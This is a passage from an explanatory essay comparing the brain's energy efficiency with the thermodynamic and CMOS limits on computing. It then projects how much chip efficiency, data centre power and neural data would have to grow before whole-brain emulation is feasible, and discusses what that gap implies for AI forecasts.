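These numbers apply to an ideal conventional computer running on 20 watts. They would be an upper limit for the brain only if it computed with ordinary FLOPs, and there is no reason to think it does. Carlsmith therefore also has to assume that a minimal useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation.

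Several of the experts he consulted found both plausible. Riedel argued that perception mostly throws information away, since trillions of photons reach the eye but the brain may only need to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or right. The physicist Jared Kaplan said that computers rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Neurons also seem to erase information when their voltage resets after a spike. The computer scientist Paul Christiano objected that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

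The observed energy use of the brain's parts is better evidence. One cortical spike dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do computation equivalent to one FLOP. The brain splits at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP per second, which would cap it at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument relies on an estimate of what biological machinery can do with ATP and, as Carlsmith acknowledges, doesn't use the Landauer limit.

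Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and that even 10^20 is probably more than enough. He doesn't treat the limit as a strict bound. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert was more sceptical, saying "we are basically clueless about how the brain's computation works".

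The cap is 7 million times higher than Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s, so it hardly affects that estimate, but it matters more for the highest ones. Simulating a whole brain with the seven-layer networks that predict the behavior of a detailed model neuron would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 200 times what an ideal 20-watt computer with current multiplier designs could do at 8 bits. If much smaller networks could not make the same predictions, the brain must compute in a way very unlike digital multiplication.

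The limit also sets a minimum power for conventional computers that simulate brains. The 10^19 FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human brain would take at least 60 watts at 16-bit precision with current multiplier designs. The 10^30 FLOP/s at the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range would take about 50 gigawatts even if each FLOP erased only 16 bits.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

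Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of complementary transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate the most 4-bit FLOPs per joule that this technology could ever deliver. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

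They gave each quantity a range instead of a single value.

| Quantity | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched per FLOP, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch starts at about ten times the Landauer limit so that switching is reliable. The number of switches comes from a published 4-bit multiplier that needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at each step. The upper figure of 3,000 allows for the circuits that control the multiplier. Ho and colleagues base that allowance on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 49,000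 transistors, or about ten times the 4,800 that a bare multiplier would need.

The capacitance of the wires in today's chips is already near the top of the range and has barely changed in 15 years. Lowering the voltage saves the most energy, because energy depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts. Ho and colleagues chose 0.1 volts as the minimum because at lower voltages it is too hard to tell transistors that are on from ones that are off. They leave out leakage, which they expect to be negligible in an optimised chip.

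At the middle of each range, transistors and wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules per FLOP. Ho and colleagues randomly sampled all the ranges thousands of times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules per FLOP. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, which gives a range of 0.04 to 1 femtojoule. The central estimate is about 600 times the Landauer limit for the 128 bits that a 4-bit multiplication erases in current designs.

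Because the work of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, Ho and colleagues divided the 4-bit ceiling by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOPs per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's rating. The same method puts Rubin, at 2,300 watts, about 170 times below the ceiling at 16 bits, 150 times at 8 bits and 310 times at 4 bits. The gap is larger at 4 bits because Rubin uses half as much energy for a 4-bit FLOP as for an 8-bit one, whereas square scaling would make it a quarter.

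The estimate also counts only the wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out fetching numbers from memory, which takes up much of the time in simulations of cortex. A chip at the ceiling could do 1,000 FLOPs with the energy the brain uses on one synaptic event, but still need far more energy than that to look up the synapse. The calculation doesn't cover analogue circuits, optical links, reversible logic or devices that compute inside their own memory, so a new kind of neuromorphic chip could exceed the ceiling.

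### Is the brain near the limit?

In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit because it pumps thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit, given its size. Both writers were interested in how far AI hardware might surpass the brain.

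Cannell estimates the energy needed to send a bit along a wire by treating the wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. He assumes that each segment loses 1 eV, the energy required for a reliable bit, as it passes the signal on. This gives about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre.

The model predicts that reading 10^15 bits from memory 3 centimetres away takes 3 kilojoules, close to the 3.4 kilojoules it takes at HBM3e's 3.44 picojoules per bit. By Cannell's figures, the brain's axons and dendrites total about a billion metres in length. Each carries about 10 bits per second, so according to the model they would need about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signals.

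Cannell's estimate for synapses treats each event as an analogue multiplication whose result is the number of ions that cross the membrane. Ions cross at random, so the noise grows with the square root of their number, and each additional bit of precision takes four times as many ions. Eight-bit precision takes about 4^8, or 65,000, ions, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At about 0.1 eV per ion, the brain's synapses would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

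The number of ions in Cannell's model is close to the 200,000 that Attwell and Laughlin used for one vesicle, which he takes as support for the model. But the result depends heavily on the synapse's precision. A synapse with 4.7 bits, the estimate that Olin-Ammentorp uses, needs only about 700 ions and a hundredth of the energy. Cannell replies that synapses vary in size and that the most precise ones dominate the average.

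In total, he accounts for 0.2 to 2 watts of the roughly 10 watts he assigns to the brain, which puts the brain's power use at 5 to 50 times his limit.

### Objections to Cannell's estimate

The main posted reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, challenges each part of the argument. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but the laws of physics don't require a computer to lose that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that every conventional computer does lose it, and that reliably lowering a barrier is a bit operation that uses just as much energy. The counter-argument is that the barrier moves the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit holds, so moving it creates no information to erase. That seems right, since Landauer's analysis relies on moving energy levels in a fixed pattern. This doesn't show that anyone could build such a device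 without its controls using more energy than it saves.

The reply also rejects the comparison with analogue multiplication. A digital 8-bit multiplication must use at least the energy needed to erase its two 8-bit inputs, which is under 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's synapse. This minimum assumes that all the intermediate steps are reversible. A conventional multiplier makes 512 erasures, and at 1 eV each it would use about 500 eV, still about a twelfth of the analogue figure. Cannell objects that this leaves out the wires inside the multiplier.

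Moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum either. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine could in principle recover the energy that set it moving. Light and superconducting wires can carry signals with very little loss. Cannell considers them impractical for short connections on a chip, because light's wavelength is about a thousand times that of an electron and superconductors need extreme cold. The reply treats these as engineering problems that a future inventor might solve.

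Cannell and a commenter also discussed whether a smaller brain could save energy through shorter wires. Cannell had used a formula for objects that cool by radiating to argue that a brain a tenth of the size at the same power would overheat. The commenter pointed out that blood cools the brain by direct contact, and calculated that halving the brain's width would halve the wiring energy and leave its temperature unchanged. Cannell doubted this because the surface area for shedding heat would shrink fourfold.

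Cannell later said that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so each time. With that qualification, much of the disagreement is about which machines the word "limit" should cover. Whether reliable erasure must dissipate 1 eV is a question of physics, and the disputes over wires and cooling are mostly about engineering. How precise a synapse is remains a question for neuroscience, and the answer alone can change Cannell's figure for synapses by a factor of 100.

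### Where computation starts in a neuron

How far a neuron is above the Landauer limit depends on which of its activities count as computing. In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) first calculated the energy in the usual way. Charging a neuron's membrane from about −66 to −50 millivolts, which must happen before it fires, takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, that is 4.5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, more than 10 million times the Landauer limit. Including inhibitory inputs and leakage raises the ratio to over 10^8, or over 10^9 by another of their figures.

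They then separated communication from computation inside the cell. A spike starts at the initial segment, the part of the axon next to the cell body, when enough sodium channels there open. Levy and colleagues count everything that carries a signal from a synapse to those channels as communication, and only adding up the opened channels as computation. By this definition, communication accounts for 99.998% of the energy.

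Levy and colleagues propose that the last few inputs before a spike use close to kT ln 2 per bit. They reason that if about 5,000 inputs together raise the neuron's voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes about 3.2 microvolts by the time it reaches the initial segment. Random thermal motion makes the voltage there fluctuate by about 3.8 microvolts, so an average input is about as small as it could be without disappearing into the noise. The proposal applies only to that final step, since the remainder as a whole, 0.002% of an energy 10^8 times the limit, is still 2,000 times the limit.

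Where to draw the line between communication and computation is a choice. In Levy and Calvert's later energy split for the whole cortex, communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation, while the 2014 division within a neuron gives a ratio of about 50,000. Chips would also look more efficient if communication were counted separately. In one 2004 measurement, wires accounted for about half of a processor's switching energy, and every fetch from memory would also count as communication.

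## How much hardware would have to improve

Today's chips use a few hundred times more energy per FLOP than ordinary CMOS logic would at its estimated ceiling, so simulating a brain could become far cheaper without any new physics. The usual way to estimate how soon is an argument with five premises:

1. Simulating a brain at a given level of detail takes a certain number of operations per second.
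2. A chip uses a certain amount of energy on each operation.
3. Whoever runs the simulation can get a certain amount of power.
4. The energy efficiency of chips doubles every so many years.
5. Chips won't reach a physical floor before they are efficient enough.

Multiplying the operations per second by the energy of each gives the power needed, and dividing that by the power available gives the improvement needed. Then

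years = doubling time × log2(improvement needed)

where log2 counts doublings, so a thousandfold improvement takes about ten of them. A tenfold error in the number of operations moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years if efficiency doubles every two years. The estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap start at 10^15 FLOP/s and reach 10^30 even before its most detailed level, which follows single molecules. That range alone is 50 doublings wide, or a century, so the answer depends mostly on how much detail a simulation needs.

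### How fast efficiency doubles

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has historically doubled every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which lists work up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. Data centre records imply a similar rate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten. Capacity per watt therefore grows about 1.4-fold a year, or doubles every 1.9 years. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Epoch estimates the power of some sites by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip.

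Older data suggest slower progress. A copy of Epoch's 2023 hardware report on the Longterm Wiki gives a doubling time of 3.0 years for GPUs built for machine learning and 2.7 years for GPUs in general.

The trend also depends on the number format. In October 2024 the most efficient chip on Epoch's list at 16 bits was Meta's MTIA, which could do up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, or 0.48 picojoules per FLOP. NVIDIA's Blackwell only matches that, and Blackwell Ultra and Rubin use more energy per FLOP. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, the efficiency of NVIDIA's chips improved at a rate that would double it every 14 years at 16 bits and every 2.8 years at 8 bits. At 32 bits, the general-purpose units did not become more efficient.

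Epoch AI finds that chips' speed at 16 bits has grown by 36% a year, and their speed at 32 bits at a similar rate, but their power use has grown too. Some of the stall at 32 bits is due to NVIDIA's choice, since AMD's MI325X, from 2024, does 160 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, twice as many as Blackwell Ultra.

The cortical benchmark has improved at about the same rate as the chips. Energy per synaptic event halved every 1.9 years between the V100 in 2018 and the RTX 4090 in 2023. From the V100 to the four IPUs in 2026 it halved every 1.6 years, or every 1.9 if the IPUs' server and power supplies drew another 300 watts. The agreement with Epoch's two-year figure for chips is partly luck, because much of the benchmark's gain came from better software and from moving the synapses from external memory onto the chip, which can be done only once.

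### Three projections

The table uses a doubling time of two years, with a range of 1.5 to 3. All the simulations run in real time.

| Simulation | Power on current hardware | Target | Doublings | Years | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point neurons, 10^14 synapses | 4–23 MW | 1 GW | none | 0 | – |
| Electrophysiology, 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 7 GW | 1 GW | 2.8 | 6 | 4–8 |
| Electrophysiology, 32-bit arithmetic | 100 GW | 1 GW | 6.6 | 13 | 10–20 |
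| Point neurons, 10^14 events per second | 1.3 MW | 20 W | 16 | 32 | 24–48 |

**Point neurons in a data centre** need no improvement in chips, so the CMOS ceiling doesn't matter here. The 4 to 23 megawatts in the table comes from scaling up the IPU and RTX 4090 results. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons independently estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. At 700 watts each, they would draw 14 megawatts, which is within that range. Even if the brain has 10^15 synapses, the model would need 42 to 230 megawatts, and the largest data centres have around a gigawatt of power. The remaining difficulty is speed, as Schons expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data.

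Simulating **electrophysiology**, with compartments and ion channels in each neuron, takes 100 gigawatts at the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s and the H100's 32-bit efficiency. Reaching 1 gigawatt requires 100 femtojoules per FLOP and would take 13 years, until about 2040. The efficiency ceiling allows this, since applying the square scaling of Ho and colleagues to 32-bit arithmetic gives about 14 femtojoules per FLOP. If their central estimate is too optimistic by one standard deviation, the ceiling is 68 femtojoules, which still meets the target, but with little margin.

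Progress since the H100 is a reason to doubt this projection. Two doublings in the four years since 2022 would have cut the 100 gigawatts to 25, but Rubin would need 180 gigawatts on its general-purpose units, or 60 if the program could do its 32-bit arithmetic on the Tensor Cores.

**Matching the brain's 20 watts** is the hardest of the three. At 10^14 events per second and 13 nanojoules per event, the IPUs would draw 1.3 megawatts, about 66,000 times the brain's power. If the simulated neurons fired as often as the benchmark's do, the IPUs would draw 4.2 megawatts, and the projected time to reach 20 watts would be 35 years instead of 32.

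Ordinary chips would reach their efficiency limit long before then. The H100 would need about 7.7 doublings of efficiency to reach it at 16 bits, a factor of about 207, and about 9.5 doublings at 32 bits. The remaining improvement, a factor of roughly 90 to 300, would have to come from wasting less energy on things other than arithmetic. There is plenty of this waste to remove, since an event that uses 13 nanojoules needs only about ten FLOPs.

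The addition itself takes well under the brain's 200 femtojoules per event, but fetching the synapse's seven bytes from HBM3e takes 193 picojoules, almost a thousand times as much. Reading them from a small memory on the chip still takes about 7 picojoules. Today's wires use roughly 0.1 picojoules to move a bit one millimetre, so 200 femtojoules would carry the seven bytes about 0.04 millimetres. Lowering the voltage to 0.1 volts, the least that Ho and colleagues consider workable, would extend that to nearly 2 millimetres. The synapses would therefore have to sit among the arithmetic units, which is the idea behind neuromorphic chips. Extrapolating from GPUs gives little indication of when someone will build such a machine at the scale of a brain.

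### How much power a simulation could get

The largest AI data centers already have about the gigawatt of power capacity listed in the table. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November, xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch's figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They describe what the computing hardware could draw, excluding cooling, and a site doesn't always run at capacity.

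Epoch estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so a site that drew 1 gigawatt in total would supply its GPUs with about 400 megawatts. Fitting the electrophysiology model inside such a site would add 1.3 doublings, or nearly three years, to the projection.

Epoch expects the largest upcoming site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Growing from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts in about 18 months means doubling every 16 months, slower than the ten-month trend, though companies may still announce a larger site. If power kept doubling every ten months and efficiency every two years, a single site could run the electrophysiology model in about four years, but it would draw about 25 gigawatts, and no one has plans for a site near that size. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt-scale site takes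 about two years to build, so doubling a site's power takes about as long as waiting for chips that are twice as efficient.

In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. About a quarter of the planned power would then be in use.

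No single project could get the full 100 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that all US AI data centres together could demand that much by the end of the decade if the trend continues. All of US industry averaged 120 gigawatts in 2025. The largest US power plant generates around 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky expects AI companies to get past that limit by linking distant data centres with optical fibre.

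A brain simulation would be harder to split between sites than language model training. A signal in optical fibre covers about 20 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, the time step of the cortical benchmark. The two halves of a simulated brain running in real time could be 1,000 kilometres apart only if every axon between them had a delay of at least 5 milliseconds.

Scientists would also have to pay for the site. Companies build these data centres to train and sell AI models, whereas the largest brain simulations have run on machines that draw 30 to 42 megawatts. That is enough power to simulate a brain with point neurons, but an electrophysiology model limited to 40 megawatts would need 11 doublings of energy efficiency instead of 7, which adds nine years.

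### Running slower, and replacing the neurons

A simulation that runs 100 times slower than real time needs about a hundredth of the power, so by this estimate a gigawatt site could run the electrophysiology model now. Simulating a minute of brain activity would take 100 minutes and use about 1,700 megawatt-hours. That might be fine for studying a seizure, but simulating a year of learning would take a century, and the simulated brain would be too slow to control a body in the real world.

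Running the simulation more slowly doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Schons gives 1 to 100 kilobytes per neuron for a fairly simple model, so 86 billion neurons would need 8.6 petabytes at the upper end. Storing that would take about 107,000 H100s, which would draw 75 megawatts at full power. Slowing down doesn't help with the 20-watt target either, because the energy used per synaptic event stays the same, or rises as idle chips keep drawing power.

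Learned approximations could save more. The seven-layer networks that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained to predict a detailed model neuron would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain, a fifth of the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. Running these networks on Tensor Cores would save even more. At the H100's 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, the simulation would take 1.4 gigawatts instead of 100, equivalent to about six doublings of energy efficiency. At Rubin's 8-bit rating, it would take 260 megawatts.

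Both figures assume the chips run at peak, which requires many neurons to share one network, so that the chip can load its weights once and apply them to thousands of cells. If every neuron needed its own network, the chip would have to fetch weights that it uses only once. The networks also imitate a model neuron, and nobody has shown that small errors in each cell stay small when billions of cells feed into each other. But smaller networks might be enough, as one was for the model neuron without NMDA channels. This seems the most promising way to bring the electrophysiology projection forward, and it depends more on neuroscience than on chip design.

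### Memory and links between chips

The doubling time for FLOPs is the wrong measure for a program that spends its energy moving data. Epoch's 2023 report found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while arithmetic performance doubled every 2.3 years. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

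Memory bandwidth per chip has grown faster since then, but mostly because the chips draw more power. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Wing, compares NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 with Rubin. Low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold and memory bandwidth 11-fold. The A100 was rated at 400 watts, and Rubin is rated at about 2,300. Bandwidth per watt therefore only about doubled in six years, while arithmetic per watt rose nearly tenfold. At that pace, the 16 doublings needed to simulate a brain on 20 watts would take around a century if all of them had to come from improvements in external memory.

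Newer evidence, however, suggests that manufacturers have started putting more into memory and links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index of how well hardware runs AI models that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures are totals for all chips sold, so they include growth in the number of chips. NVIDIA claims in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* that Blackwell produces up to 50 times more output per megawatt than the H100's generation on one language model.

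Brain simulations would get only part of these gains. Bigger memories and faster links help any program that is short of them, but a language model can also use each value it fetches from memory for many users, which a simulation of a single brain can't do.

### The shortage of data

Faster hardware would not produce a working emulation by itself, because nobody has the measurements to put into it. In their short web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues call experimental data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and Schons estimates that a single computer chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. The hardware to emulate the worm has therefore existed for some forty years, but nobody has fully emulated one. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons for a few minutes, while the worm is immobilised.

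The formula at the start of this section also applies to recording neurons. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion data points per second. The best optical methods record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million data points per second. Closing this 860,000-fold gap would take about 20 doublings. He puts past progress at a thousandfold in 40 years, or a doubling every four years, and at that rate the gap would close in about 80 years. The 2025 report's executive summary gives a faster pace, roughly a hundredfold since 2008, which would shorten the time to about 50 years.

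An emulation may not need a recording of every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will have to infer much of a mammalian brain's activity from partial data, because physical limits prevent them from recording all of it. Maps of the wiring are also getting cheaper much faster than recordings. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost at least $7 billion, mostly to pay people to correct the software's tracing errors. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough, because researchers can swell the tissue to make imaging easier, use protein labels to colour each neuron differently, and correct the tracing with AI. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

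More data would also show how much hardware is necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues propose first studying worms, fish larvae and fruit flies to work out which biological details an emulation needs. They think emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. If point neurons were good enough for a fly, that would be some evidence that the hardware projected for simulating electrophysiology is unnecessary.

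### What the gap means for forecasts of AI

Some people think the brain's efficiency suggests that AI with human-like abilities is a long way off, because it will need far more efficient hardware. There is evidence that energy is holding AI back, or at least that progress takes a lot of it. Epoch finds that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. Improvements in energy efficiency account for a factor of 1.4, and Ostrovsky reports that the power used for training doubles each year. The remaining factor of about 1.8 has to come from longer training runs and better use of the chips. If electricity supply couldn't keep up, growth would slow.

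Training also takes much more energy than a human education. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 FLOPs for training a recent leading model, which would take 7 × 10^13 joules at the H100's peak rating. A brain running on 20 watts for 30 years uses 1.9 × 10^10 joules, about 3,700 times less. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since one trained model can serve a billion people.

Others conclude that brain-like ability needs no biological detail, and recent AI supports them more strongly. Language models don't simulate neurons, and Schons compares them with aeroplanes, which fly without copying feathers. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Hardware efficiency kept growing at about its usual 40% a year, and no change in the energy per simulated synaptic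 event could explain the faster progress. The index is built from benchmarks, so it leaves out much of what a brain does, including moving a body.

The gap in energy per operation matters less than it seems because a chatbot can answer a short message with relatively few operations. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes roughly 10^14 FLOPs and 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is 22 picojoules per FLOP, about a thousand times the 0.02 picojoules a brain would use if it did the equivalent of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts. But a brain uses as much energy as the whole reply in less than two minutes. AI agents that work on a task for hours use much more energy than a single reply.

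The gap measured in simulations of cortex, 66,000-fold or more, is a poor guide to when AI will match people at any given task, because it applies to machines that copy synapses, and no leading AI system does. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks is more useful for forecasting, but hardware is not enough without the right software. A single H100 has had a peak rating of about 10^15 FLOP/s since 2022. Efficiency matters more for how many copies of a capable system the world can afford to run.

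The gap matters for forecasts in which emulated people become a source of intelligent labour. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, Schons's 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour to run one simplified brain, probably slower than a real one. The same chips could in principle produce about 200,000 chatbot replies a second at their peak rating, or 30,000 at the 15% of peak that NVIDIA's projection implies for the H100. Schons writes that he first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI share human values, but that the speed of AI development has made him less sure of that. He now expects the first human brain to run on a computer within a few decades, and puts more weight on emulation's value to medicine and neuroscience.
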